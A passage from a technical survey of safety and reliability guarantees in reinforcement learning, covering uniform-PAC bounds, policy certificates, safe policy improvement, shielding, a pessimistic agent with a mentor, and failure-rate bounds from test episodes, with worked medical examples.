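UBEV keeps a separate count for every state, action and step, which is impossible when there are too many states to visit. Later work replaces this table with a function of d known features. He and colleagues gave the first uniform-PAC algorithms of this type, one for single decisions and one, called FLUTE, for tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Standard methods fit one regression to all k past episodes, and the ln k in their margins again lets the learner keep returning to bad actions. He and colleagues' algorithms instead sort observations into levels by how uncertain the learner was at the time. Each level contains only finitely many observations, which removes the ln k. The learner computes an optimistic estimate from each level and uses the lowest. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*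 (2023) extends such guarantees from linear functions to classes with a limited "eluder dimension", which measures how long functions in the class can keep taking unexpected values at new points.

The most recent result is *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026). It assumes that the value of every policy is linear in the features, an assumption that still holds if more features are added. From an episode, the algorithm stores only the last insufficiently explored action it tried and the total reward from that step on. All later states in the episode are already well explored, and the algorithm has frozen its choices in them, so the stored reward remains a valid sample even after the policy changes elsewhere.

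| Work | Setting | Limit on N_ε, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues | table of S states and A actions | at most S²AH⁴/ε² |
| He and colleagues | single decisions, linear rewards | d²/ε² |
| He and colleagues | linear rewards and transition probabilities | d³H⁵/ε² |
| Ke and colleagues | linear values, deterministic transitions | d²H⁶/ε² |

The guarantee weakens if the values are only approximately linear, with an error of up to κ. In the simpler version of the algorithm for a single ε, the limit holds only for ε above a constant times √d·H·κ. The regret bound also gains a term proportional to T, so it no longer implies that the average gap per episode goes to zero.

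Ke and colleagues require deterministic transitions, meaning an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Starting states and rewards can be random. Given the starting state, the policy determines the whole path of the episode. Ke and colleagues measure the gap from that state, so only noise in the rewards can make the episode's return differ from the policy's value. If the rewards are also free of noise, the gap equals the reward the episode lost compared with the best policy, and counting poor policies is the same as counting poor episodes. This equivalence fails in environment 1 because the gamble's reward is random.

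Ke and colleagues leave random transitions as an open problem, because observing one path from an action then no longer shows that the other paths from it are well explored. Steier lists another open problem for kernel methods and over-parameterised models (those with more adjustable parameters than data points). Existing uniform-PAC results for flexible models rely on assumptions that users can rarely check, and he calls for guarantees whose conditions users can test on their own data.

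## Policy certificates issued before each episode

A uniform-PAC bound limits how many episodes of a learning run use a poor policy, but it doesn't identify them. The user sees only the total reward of each episode, which is one random sample from a policy of unknown value. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed in *Policy Certificates* that, before each episode, a learner should output its policy along with an interval for the policy's value and an upper bound on the policy's optimality gap. A person can then step in if these bounds aren't good enough. For example, a doctor might choose the treatment herself.

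### The definition

Before episode k, the learner observes the context, such as a patient's background, and outputs

- a policy πₖ
- an interval Iₖ for its value V(πₖ)
- a bound εₖ on its gap Δₖ, which must be at least the width of Iₖ

Value and gap refer to the context of episode k, since different patients may have different best treatments. The first requirement is that all certificates are correct together:

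P( V(πₖ) ∈ Iₖ and Δₖ ≤ εₖ, for all k ) ≥ 1 − δ

A learner could meet this trivially by always giving the interval from 0 to H and a gap bound of H. The definition therefore adds a limit F on the size of the certificates, which has to hold on the same event. It comes in two versions:

- **Cumulative**: ε₁ + … + ε_T ≤ F(T), for all T
- **Mistake**: the number of episodes with εₖ > ε is at most F(ε), for all ε

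Dann and colleagues call this an IPOC bound, for "individual policy certificates". The mistake version is the stronger one. It implies a uniform-PAC bound with the same F, because every episode with a gap above ε also has a certificate above ε. A uniform-PAC bound does not imply an IPOC bound, because a uniform-PAC learner need not output certificates.

Certificates also make it easier to stop learning and keep one policy. If at most 1,000 certificates exceed ε, at least one of the first 1,001 does not, and the user can see which. In a task without contexts, the policy with that certificate has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With only a uniform-PAC bound, the user would have to pick the policy from a random episode and accept the additional risk that it is a poor one.

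### How ORLC computes a certificate

ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") is the paper's algorithm for tasks with a table of states and actions. Like UBEV, it plans optimistically, but it computes a lower estimate alongside the upper one. Before each episode it takes these steps:

1. For every state s and action a, it counts the n past uses and computes the average reward r̂(s, a) and the observed frequencies P̂(s′ | s, a) of the next states.
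2. Working backwards from step H, it computes an upper and a lower estimate from the same model:

   Q⁺ₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) + ψₕ(s, a)

   Q⁻ₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′) − ψₕ(s, a)

It keeps both between 0 and H − h + 1, as pessimistic value iteration does.
3. In each state, it picks the action with the highest upper estimate and sets V⁺ₕ(s) and V⁻ₕ(s) to that action's upper and lower estimates.
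4. It outputs the policy, the interval from V⁻₁(s₁) to V⁺₁(s₁) for the starting state s₁, and the interval's width, εₖ.

The width bounds the gap because, on the good event, V⁺₁ is at least the value of the best policy and V⁻₁ is at most the value of πₖ.

The margin ψ combines several terms, which all shrink with

φ(n) = √( (0.52/n) · (1.4 · ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)) )

As in UBEV, the term ln ln n keeps the margins valid at every sample size at once.

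The lower estimate was harder to justify than the upper one. The policy πₖ depends on the same data as the model, so its value at the next step does too, and a concentration inequality for fixed quantities doesn't apply. A standard remedy is to bound the error of the whole transition table, but this widens the margins by a factor of about √S. Dann and colleagues instead apply the inequality to the value of the best policy, which is fixed, and then account for the difference between that value and the value of πₖ. The difference is at most V⁺ − V⁻, which the algorithm has already computed. They also use V⁺ − V⁻ to tighten the upper estimate, so the certificates speed up learning as well.

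Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

The first term matches the lower bound for tasks whose transition probabilities don't change from step to step. UBEV allows them to change, which partly explains its larger factor of H⁴. But the first term dominates only when ε is below about 1/(SH). With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each term there is already 320 million episodes.

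### Certificates in simulated tasks

In the main experiment, Dann and colleagues simulated a task with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, where rewards depend on a 10-dimensional context. Halfway through the 4 million episodes, they changed how often each kind of context occurred. The true gap and the certificates both jumped. Over the whole run, the two had a correlation of 0.94, although the learner never observes the gap.

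The shift changed which contexts arrived, but not what an action does in a given context. A certificate can't be expected to reveal a change in an action's effects. If a drug's formula changes, for example, the old records still count towards n, so the margins stay narrow and the certificate may become false.

In a second task, with a single decision among 40 actions, the correlation was 0.88. Of the cases where the certificate was above 0.2, a little over 42 percent had a true gap above 0.2. A person who stepped in at that threshold would therefore have done so unnecessarily more than half the time, but on the good event they would never have missed a gap above 0.2.

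The limit on large certificates assumes that the learner runs every policy it outputs, because those runs provide the data that narrow the margins. If doctors always take over for rare conditions, the certificates for those conditions may never improve.

These two experiments used ORLC-SI, a variant for rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in the context. ORLC-SI has only the cumulative guarantee. Dann and colleagues construct a task with two actions and two alternating contexts, where the algorithm's certificates exceed a given ε infinitely often, for any ε below 1. The average certificate still shrinks to zero, but some patients continue to receive poor certificates.

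A third experiment had 100 actions and no contexts. Both the gap and the certificates rose whenever the learner tried an inferior action. A simple measure of context familiarity would have missed these increases. In tasks with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC also found the optimal policy much faster than UBEV and another optimistic method, UCBVI-BF, and its advantage was larger with 50-step episodes than with 10-step ones.

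### A patient with a good certificate and a 1 percent risk

The interval covers the average return over all the ways the coming episode could go. Dann and colleagues stress this, explaining that "one in general cannot hope to accurately predict the sum of rewards". Their terminology can obscure this, because they call Iₖ a "return certificate" and use "return" for the expected total reward, which we call value.

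Suppose that environment 1 is a clinic with one kind of patient. The gamble is a new drug that causes a severe reaction in 1 percent of patients, and the steady action is an older drug that never does. With δ = 0.05 and the tighter margins from the paper's appendix, a patient about to receive the new drug gets the following certificate, assuming that its average so far is exactly 0.99:

| Earlier uses of the new drug | Interval for the value | Bound on the gap | Risk of a severe reaction |
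|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.915 to 1 | 0.085 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.966 to 1 | 0.034 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.015 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.988 to 0.992 | 0.005 | 1% |

More data makes the certificate more precise but doesn't change the patient's risk. Among the next 1,000 patients on the drug, we expect 10 severe reactions even if all 1,000 certificates are correct.

The safest patient can even have the worst certificate. After 100,000 uses of the new drug and about 580 of the old one, the old drug's upper estimate is still high enough for ORLC to try it again. The patient who receives it can't have a severe reaction, but their certificate has an interval from 0.80 to 1 and a gap bound of 0.20.

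In this example, a severe reaction is the only way to lose reward on the new drug, so the lower end of the interval gives an upper bound on the risk of one. After 10,000 uses, that bound is 3.4 percent. If the reward did not depend on reactions, the patient could learn nothing about them from the interval.

The certificate also reflects only what the patient's record contains. Suppose the 1 percent of patients who carry a certain gene variant all have a severe reaction, no other patients do, and nobody tests for the variant. Carriers then receive the same certificate as everyone else, and it is still correct because it averages over all patients with the same record.

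### Certificates valid separately and together

Two guarantees for a series of certificates look almost the same:

- **Separate**: P( Δₖ ≤ εₖ ) ≥ 1 − δ, for each k
- **Joint**: P( Δₖ ≤ εₖ for all k ) ≥ 1 − δ

For 1,000 certificates at δ = 0.01, they allow the following:

| | Separate, with independent errors | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false certificates | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Probability that all 1,000 are true | may be as low as 0.004% | at least 99% |

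The limit on the expected number of false certificates is the same because a joint guarantee allows all 1,000 certificates to be false on 1 percent of runs. Environment 2 has this pattern, where failures are rare but happen all at once.

The IPOC definition requires the bounds for all episodes to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Steier credits policy certificates to Dann and colleagues, but his definition only requires each bound Uₜ "at episode t" to hold separately with that probability. It also averages the gap over starting states, so it isn't specific to the next patient.

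A guarantee that holds for each episode separately is enough for a single check. In Steier's worked example, a team computes a certificate of 0.12 for a policy in a grid world and deploys the policy because the certificate is below the tolerance of 0.15. But he also recommends tracking the certificate Uₜ across episodes and deploying once it falls below the tolerance, which requires the certificates to be jointly valid. Suppose every policy has a gap of 0.20, and each certificate independently has a 1 percent chance of falling below 0.15. Within 100 checks, the team has a 63 percent chance of deploying a policy it should have rejected. Within 1,000 checks, the chance is over 99.99 percent.

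Certificates from one growing log are not independent, so false ones accumulate more slowly than independent ones would, but they still accumulate unless the margins hold at all times simultaneously. Monitoring is therefore sound with ORLC's certificates but not with every method that meets Steier's definition. If the number of checks is known in advance, a union bound can extend a guarantee that holds for each check separately to cover all of them together. For 1,000 checks at a total δ of 0.01, this makes Hoeffding margins about 1.5 times as wide as for a single check at the same δ.

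### Certificates from a fixed log

Pessimistic value iteration, the offline method of Jin and colleagues, produces a certificate as a by-product. Their bound on the gap depends on the unknown path of the best policy, but the user can read the pessimistic value V̂₁(s) directly from the algorithm's output. On the good event,

V̂₁(s) ≤ V(π̂; s), for every starting state s

This follows from the proof of their theorem, in which no shortfall is negative. A hospital can look up a lower bound for each patient on arrival. It can also restrict the learned policy to patients whose bound exceeds some threshold, because all the bounds hold together on one event. In environment 1, with 1,000 records of each action, δ = 0.05 and an average of 0.99 for the gamble, the certified value is 0.943. Unlike ORLC's certificates, this value never changes, because deployment adds no data to the log.

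Certifying the gap offline also requires an upper bound on the best policy's value. One can compute this bound by adding the penalties instead of subtracting them and reserving part of δ for the second calculation. But an action missing from the log keeps the highest possible upper estimate, so the bound on the gap can remain too large to be useful.

Other methods put an interval around the value of any given policy. Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate value functions. A correct candidate's current value equals, on average, the reward plus its discounted value at the next state. The method discards candidates that violate this equality too strongly in any of several weighted averages over the log. The lowest and highest starting values among the remaining candidates are the ends of the interval.

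With probability at least 1 − δ, these intervals are correct for all policies in a finite class at once, if the candidates include a suitable function for each policy. The user can therefore choose the policy whose interval has the highest lower end, and that interval needs no further correction. The chosen policy is also worth at least any other policy's value minus that other policy's uncertainty. For example, if one policy is worth 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.30 and another is worth 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, the chosen policy is worth at least 0.65. These values are averages over starting states, so the interval applies to the patient population and not to one patient.

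A team that can run the finished policy for some test episodes can use those episodes to certify it instead. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) does this for neural network policies and finds that a relatively small number of test episodes gives tight bounds. "Risk" here means expected loss, as is usual in this branch of learning theory, so these certificates also concern an average. The method builds its bound in T rounds and allows each round a failure probability of δ/T.

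### Certificates for tail risk

Dann and colleagues left it to future work to develop certificates for the variability of returns, and gave conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an example. CVaR is the average return over the worst episodes, such as the 10 percent with the lowest returns. Later work has mostly addressed tail risk for fixed policies, rather than for a learner that changes its policy before each episode.

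*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) estimates CVaR from 100 episodes of each policy and compares it with a cost budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and 90 episodes have a cost of 10 each while the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average cost of 19 is within the budget, but the CVaR, here the average over the ten worst episodes, is 100. A policy can also pass the CVaR test and exceed the budget in some episodes. If nine of the ten worst episodes have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 60, the CVaR is 24. These CVaR estimates have no confidence level, so they are not certificates in the sense used here.

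*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does provide high-probability lower bounds, for policies whose observations an adversary may disturb. It measures performance by an exponential utility, which gives low returns extra weight. One standard form scores a policy by

−(1/β) · ln E[ exp(−β · return) ]

With β = 5, the gamble in environment 1 scores 0.82 and the steady action scores 0.90, which reverses their ranking by value. A certificate for such a score reflects rare failures but doesn't show how often they occur.

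A certificate for a quantile does limit how often failures occur. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies single decisions, such as which language model should answer a request, and certifies that at most 1 percent of future requests will cost more than a fixed budget. The paper separates this 1 percent from the confidence level, which concerns the random log. This is a two-level guarantee with p̄ = 0.01.

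The method estimates how often a policy overruns the budget by reweighting the log, giving more weight to decisions the policy would make more often than the behaviour policy. It then adds a margin that covers all candidate policies at once and certifies those whose upper bound is at most 1 percent. If none qualifies, it returns "inconclusive". Suppose there are 20 candidates, the log contains five actions equally often, and a good candidate exceeds the budget in 0.5 percent of cases. With δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 38,000 records. Making δ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles this number, as does halving both the permitted and the actual rate of overruns.

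The log must also show which action caused each overrun. If it contains only weighted indicators of the requests that stayed within budget, a 99th percentile can require on the order of 100 times as much data. Storing the totals of the weights and of their squares avoids this increase. The certificate assumes a log of fixed size, so Bourigault and Bourigault warn against adding data until a policy passes.

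*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applies the same two-level structure to clinical decisions but uses ε and δ differently. ε bounds the probability, over the calibration data, that any certified claim is false, and δ bounds how often the policy takes a wrong action among severe cases. Readers used to PAC bounds could mistake δ for a confidence parameter. If no policy meets the requirements, the method can still select one, but it reports the result as descriptive and issues no certificate.

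## Guarantees described as safe and whether they cover every episode

With policy certificates, the user judges whether a policy is good enough. Other methods set a requirement in advance and call any policy that meets it safe. The requirement varies by method, and most versions still allow individual episodes to fail.

| Guarantee | What it protects | What is random | What can still happen in one episode |
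|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy improvement | average return, compared with the policy already in use | the log, or the unknown environment given the log | any outcome, including harm that the old policy never caused |
| Seldonian constraint | the average of a measure of harm that the user defines | the log | the harm itself, often at up to the old policy's rate |
| Shield computed from a log | the risk left after each decision if the safest actions follow | the log | an unsafe state, with a risk that can build up over many decisions |
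| Policy that can't reach the bad outcome | freedom from failure | the log | no failure, if the log is in the good event and the assumptions hold |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | avoidance of unprecedented events | the agent's whole history | events with a precedent, events the mentor causes, and bad luck after a permitted action |

### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement starts from a baseline policy π_b, usually the behaviour policy that produced the log. The goal is a new policy with

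P( V(π̂) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a permitted margin. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a well-known algorithm for this, SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever the log is thin:

1. It counts the records of each action in each state and marks every action with fewer than N∧ records as uncertain.
2. It estimates a model of the environment from the frequencies in the log.
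3. In each state, it keeps the baseline's probability for every uncertain action and gives all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions, according to the model.
4. It evaluates the new policy in the model and repeats step 3 until the policy stops changing.

For example, suppose that doctors choose between four drugs for one condition and that N∧ is 20:

| Drug | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB probability |
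|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 0.60 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30 | 0.70 | 80% |
| C | 15% | 15 | 0.90 | 15% |
| D | 5% | 5 | 0.10 | 5% |

Drug D looks terrible, but one patient in twenty still receives it because five records are too few to justify a change. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It would give B to 85 percent of patients and D to none. This variant has no proof of safe improvement, but in most of their experiments it was safer than the version with the proof.

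"Safer" here describes results across datasets. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times with a new random log, computed the value of each learned policy, and averaged the worst 1 percent of these values. A policy with a good average return would do well on this measure even if some episodes ended in disaster. They call "safety" an overloaded term and use it to mean protection against parametric uncertainty, the risk that comes from not knowing the environment.

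A safe policy improvement can introduce disasters. In environment 1, switching from the steady action to the gamble raises the failure rate from zero to 1 percent, yet it counts as a safe policy improvement even with ζ = 0.

The margin in the theorem is

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2SA·2^S / δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

V_max is the largest possible size of a value, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes each reward count less than one a step earlier. The last term is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. Because the user chooses N∧, a smaller log makes the new policy copy the baseline more often but doesn't widen the margin. However, a useful margin requires a very large N∧. For a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term falls to 0.1 only when N∧ is about 33 million. With N∧ = 7 it is 216, although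 no two values can differ by more than 2. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran SPIBB with N∧ set to 3 and 7 in tasks with at least 26 states, where the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Laroche and colleagues define their criterion using a posterior distribution over environments and call their bounds Bayesian, whereas related methods that reweight the logged returns give frequentist bounds.

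Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, obtain a much smaller margin by changing less. Their method considers an action only if it has at least N∧ records and its estimated value is no lower than the behaviour policy's in that state. In states without such an action, it outputs "defer", and the doctor decides as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

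(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. If C is 20 in the grid example, a margin of 0.1 requires an N∧ of about 240,000 instead of 33 million. That is still far more than most hospitals have. In a test on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred more than 95 percent of the time, which leaves few changes for a physician to review. It was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' own decisions.

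Sharma and colleagues also see an advantage in their method not needing to know the behaviour policy. In their grid experiment, SPIBB did worse when it had to estimate that policy. However, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) had already proved that SPIBB keeps a guarantee when it estimates the baseline from the log, and found little loss of performance.

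### Constraints on a chosen kind of harm

A user who cares about a particular harm can constrain it directly. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call an algorithm a "Seldonian" if it satisfies

P_D( g(π̂) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is a measure of undesirable behaviour. In their version for reinforcement learning, the user scores each episode, for instance −1 if the harm occurred and 0 otherwise. The constraint then becomes p(π̂) ≤ p(π_b), so the new policy's failure rate must not exceed the old one's. This is a two-level guarantee whose limit p̄ is the old rate.

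In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing, with one day as an episode, their algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did. But if the old policy led to low blood sugar on one day in twenty, the constraint would allow the new policy to do the same.

The usual explanation of δ can be misread as a limit on failures per episode. A UMass Amherst page describes it as a limit on the probability that the algorithms "produce undesirable behavior". The algorithm produces a policy, and δ limits the chance that this policy violates the constraint. The algorithm may also report "No Solution Found" instead of returning a policy, which counts as success. If it returns a policy on only 10 percent of datasets, δ = 0.05 allows up to half of the returned policies to violate the constraint.

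Amani and Yang (2021), in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, limit expected cost at each step instead of over whole episodes. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost of the policy's choice is at most τ in every state and at every step. If the cost is the probability of moving into an unsafe state, τ = 0.001 still allows a 9.5 percent chance of entering one within 100 steps. τ can't be zero, because the method requires a known policy whose cost is strictly below τ.

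### Shielding from logged data

A shield is a list of permitted actions for each state. Most methods compute it from a known model of the dangers, but Galesloot and colleagues compute it from a log. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are. The method then works as follows:

1. It estimates the probability of every possible transition and puts an interval around it with Hoeffding's inequality. A union bound divides δ among the transitions, so all the intervals are meant to be correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.
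2. For each action, it computes the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This calculation uses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and assumes that the safest actions follow.
3. It permits the action only if that chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

SPIBB then optimises over only the permitted actions. The shield also applies to the baseline, so falling back on the baseline can't reintroduce a forbidden action. The proof is weaker than it could be because Hoeffding's inequality applies to plain frequencies, but the method centres its intervals on smoothed estimates.

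Suppose a task has 768 possible transitions, δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, and an action led directly to an unsafe state in 5 percent of its records. Without smoothing or further danger, the worst-case risk is 27 percent after 100 records and 15 percent after 500. The shield therefore forbids the action after 100 records but permits it after 500.

More data can therefore make the shield more permissive. Galesloot and colleagues found that their shielded baseline sometimes performed worse with larger logs, because more actions passed the fixed threshold. Similarly, in environment 1, extra records led the learner to an action that fails more often.

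The threshold θ doesn't limit the failure rate of an episode. The calculation for each action assumes that the safest actions follow, but the policy may choose another risky action at the next step, and the shield ignores risks already taken. Suppose every step offers a detour without risk and a shortcut with a 19 percent risk. With θ = 0.2 and accurate estimates, the shield permits the shortcut every time. A policy that takes it ten times in a row fails with probability

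1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 88%

even though every single choice met the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose this design because tracking past risk would make the computation harder.

The theorem assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold. In practice, some states have none, and the method then permits the action that comes closest, along with others of similar risk. Such states are probably common with small logs, since ten records give a margin of 0.69 in the example above.

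The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 1,000 random logs for each setting. Shielded methods generally had higher average values than unshielded ones when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the logs grew. Shielding helped most in a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states and θ = 0.01. At every log size in that game, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average than all the unshielded runs together. As in the SPIBB experiments, a run is a log and the policy learned from it, so this result concerns unlucky logs rather than unlucky episodes.

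Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether a policy's value is negative, since only unsafe states carry negative rewards. A negative value proves that the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive value may enter one too. With a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for a hole in the ice, a policy that falls into a hole in 10 percent of episodes and otherwise reaches the goal has a value of 0.8, before discounting. Direct counts of unsafe episodes would have been better evidence of safety.

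*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a shield designed for fixed datasets to a learner that collects its own data. The learner updates the shield as it goes and sometimes has to try actions the shield doesn't permit, which makes safety harder to maintain.

### When δ does bound the chance of any failure

The common misreading of δ as the risk of failure is correct in one case. Suppose that on every dataset in the good event E, the learned policy can't reach the bad outcome at all, so p(π̂) = 0. A failure can then occur only if the dataset lies outside E, and for any number of episodes N,

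P( at least one failure in N episodes ) ≤ P_D( not E ) ≤ δ

This is the combination rule for two-level guarantees with p̄ = 0. In Environment 2, for example, the risk is 4.7 percent whether there is one episode or a million.

If episodes are independent once the dataset is fixed, this is also the only case in which the misreading holds for an unlimited deployment. A policy with a positive failure rate will fail eventually, and a policy with a failure rate of zero never will. Averaging over datasets gives

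P( at least one failure, ever ) = P_D( p(π̂) > 0 )

The left side is at most δ only if all but a fraction δ of datasets lead to a policy that can't fail. Only policies learned from the remaining datasets can then fail, as in environment 2.

A log alone can't establish a failure rate of zero, because any number of successes is also compatible with a small positive rate. The user needs some additional knowledge about the environment:

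- **The possible transitions are known.** If no sequence of the policy's actions can lead to an unsafe state, p(π̂) is zero whatever the log contains, and no δ is needed. The intervals of Galesloot and colleagues can't add to this knowledge. They give every possible transition a probability above zero, so an action that might lead to an unsafe state always keeps some risk.
- **Transitions are deterministic.** Repeating the actions of a successful logged episode from the same starting state leads to the same outcome. One record of each action is then enough.
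- **Possible transitions can't be extremely rare.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 percent, enough records will reveal all of them.

The third case is the one where δ does real work. Suppose there are 1,000 possible transitions and the log contains n independent records of every action in every state. The probability that at least one possible transition is missing from the log is at most

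1,000 · 0.99ⁿ

which is below 0.05 for n = 986. On the good event, the log shows everything that can happen. If the learner finds a policy that can't reach an unsafe state through any logged transition, that policy will never reach one in deployment.

The weak point is the assumed minimum transition probability of 1 percent, because δ doesn't cover the chance that this assumption is wrong. If a transition to an unsafe state has a probability of one in a million, 986 records will almost certainly miss it. A policy that runs this risk once per episode then has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a million episodes.

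### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also bound the chance that their agent ever causes an event, but the agent keeps learning while it acts. They designed it for dangers nobody can specify in advance, and a mentor, such as a human expert, can choose actions for it.

The agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95 percent. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and prefers the plan with the highest rating. It asks the mentor to act instead if that plan's rating is zero, or if a randomly drawn model predicts that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

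Let E be an event that one can recognise from the history and the action just chosen. The theorem behind the slogan "pessimists respect precedent" is

P( the agent never causes E for the first time ) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof uses a modified model, μ_E, which matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's initial belief in this model is w(μ_E). Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from the true environment, so the ratio of the agent's beliefs in the two stays constant. While μ_E is among the models considered, any action that causes E is rated zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. The guarantee can fail only if misleading observations lower the agent's belief in μ_E to 1 − β, and the formula bounds the probability of that.

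The theorem requires the set of world-models to contain both the true environment and the doctored model. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains the doctored model by including every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and by requiring that E be easy enough to recognise within those limits. All true rewards must exceed some positive minimum. The performance results also assume that the agent considers the mentor's true policy possible. The agent then eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero.

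The probability in this bound is over the agent's entire history, including its random choices, the mentor's actions and the environment's responses, rather than over logged datasets. As in a uniform-PAC bound, the risk that the guarantee fails applies once to the whole run, not to each step.

However, the theorem doesn't prevent bad luck, such as a severe drug reaction that the environment produces after the agent has acted. If E is "a reaction has occurred", every next action satisfies it, so the agent asks the mentor to act, and the theorem holds although the patient is harmed. If E is "prescribing the risky drug", the theorem does apply, but only until the mentor first prescribes the drug.

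Cohen and Hutter discuss several objections to their result, including that w(μ_E) may be tiny. If it is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. They reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a stronger belief in the true environment. This helps only partly, because a history without E supports the doctored model and the truth equally well. A doctored model that starts a million times less plausible than the truth therefore stays that way. For any fixed β, the theorem also gives no protection against events whose doctored model has an initial weight below 1 − β.

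Another objection is that the agent is intractable unless its set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter accept this and hope that practical approximations will preserve the results. Their performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and they note that traps in general environments rule out the usual finite regret bounds.

They also proved that even an extremely pessimistic agent remains distinguishable from its mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. At every level of pessimism β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer weighing whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will, with probability 1, become 99 percent certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would reach that certainty only with small probability.

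The example exposes a gap in the theorem, because the agent's early choices make a rare event certain without violating the guarantee. If the observer's calculation is simple enough for the theorem to cover, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost never make the last choice that convinces the observer. But the observer becomes convinced anyway, so the mentor must almost always make that choice.

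## Bounds on the outcome of a single episode

A team can bound a finished policy's per-episode failure probability p(π) by running the policy and counting failures. This requires no model of the environment or estimate of value. But rare failures take many episodes to measure, and those episodes must come from the policy itself, whereas an offline log comes from the behaviour policy.

### Test episodes without a failure

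Suppose a fixed policy completes n fresh, independent episodes and none of them ends in the bad outcome. If its failure probability were above p̄, the chance of such a clean test would be below (1 − p̄)^n. The team can therefore claim that p(π) is at most p̄ if

(1 − p̄)^n ≤ δ

and this procedure produces a false claim with probability at most δ. It is a two-level guarantee in which the test episodes are the random dataset. The required numbers of clean episodes are:

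| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| p̄ = 0.001 | 2,995 | 7,598 |
| p̄ = 0.00001 | 299,572 | 760,087 |

Lowering p̄ by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many episodes, while lowering δ by the same factor takes only about 2.5 times as many. Lowering ε by that factor increases the data requirement more than lowering p̄ does, because the data needed to estimate an average return grow as 1/ε².

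A policy must fail much less often than the claimed rate to pass the test reliably. A policy that fails in exactly 0.1 percent of episodes passes the test of 2,995 episodes only 5 percent of the time, and one that fails in 0.01 percent passes 74 percent of the time. The gamble is the optimal policy in environment 1, but it fails in 1 percent of episodes, so it passes with probability about 10⁻¹³.

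The chance that a policy passes n test episodes without a failure and then fails in its first deployed episode is p(1 − p)^n, where p is its failure probability. This is at most about 0.37/n for any p, or 0.012 percent for n = 2,995. The general rule for combining the two risks gives a looser bound of 5.1 percent, because it allows for a policy that always fails once deployed but passed by luck, which is impossible in this test.

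### When some test episodes fail

If k of the n episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p̄ that solves

P( Bin(n, p̄) ≤ k ) = δ

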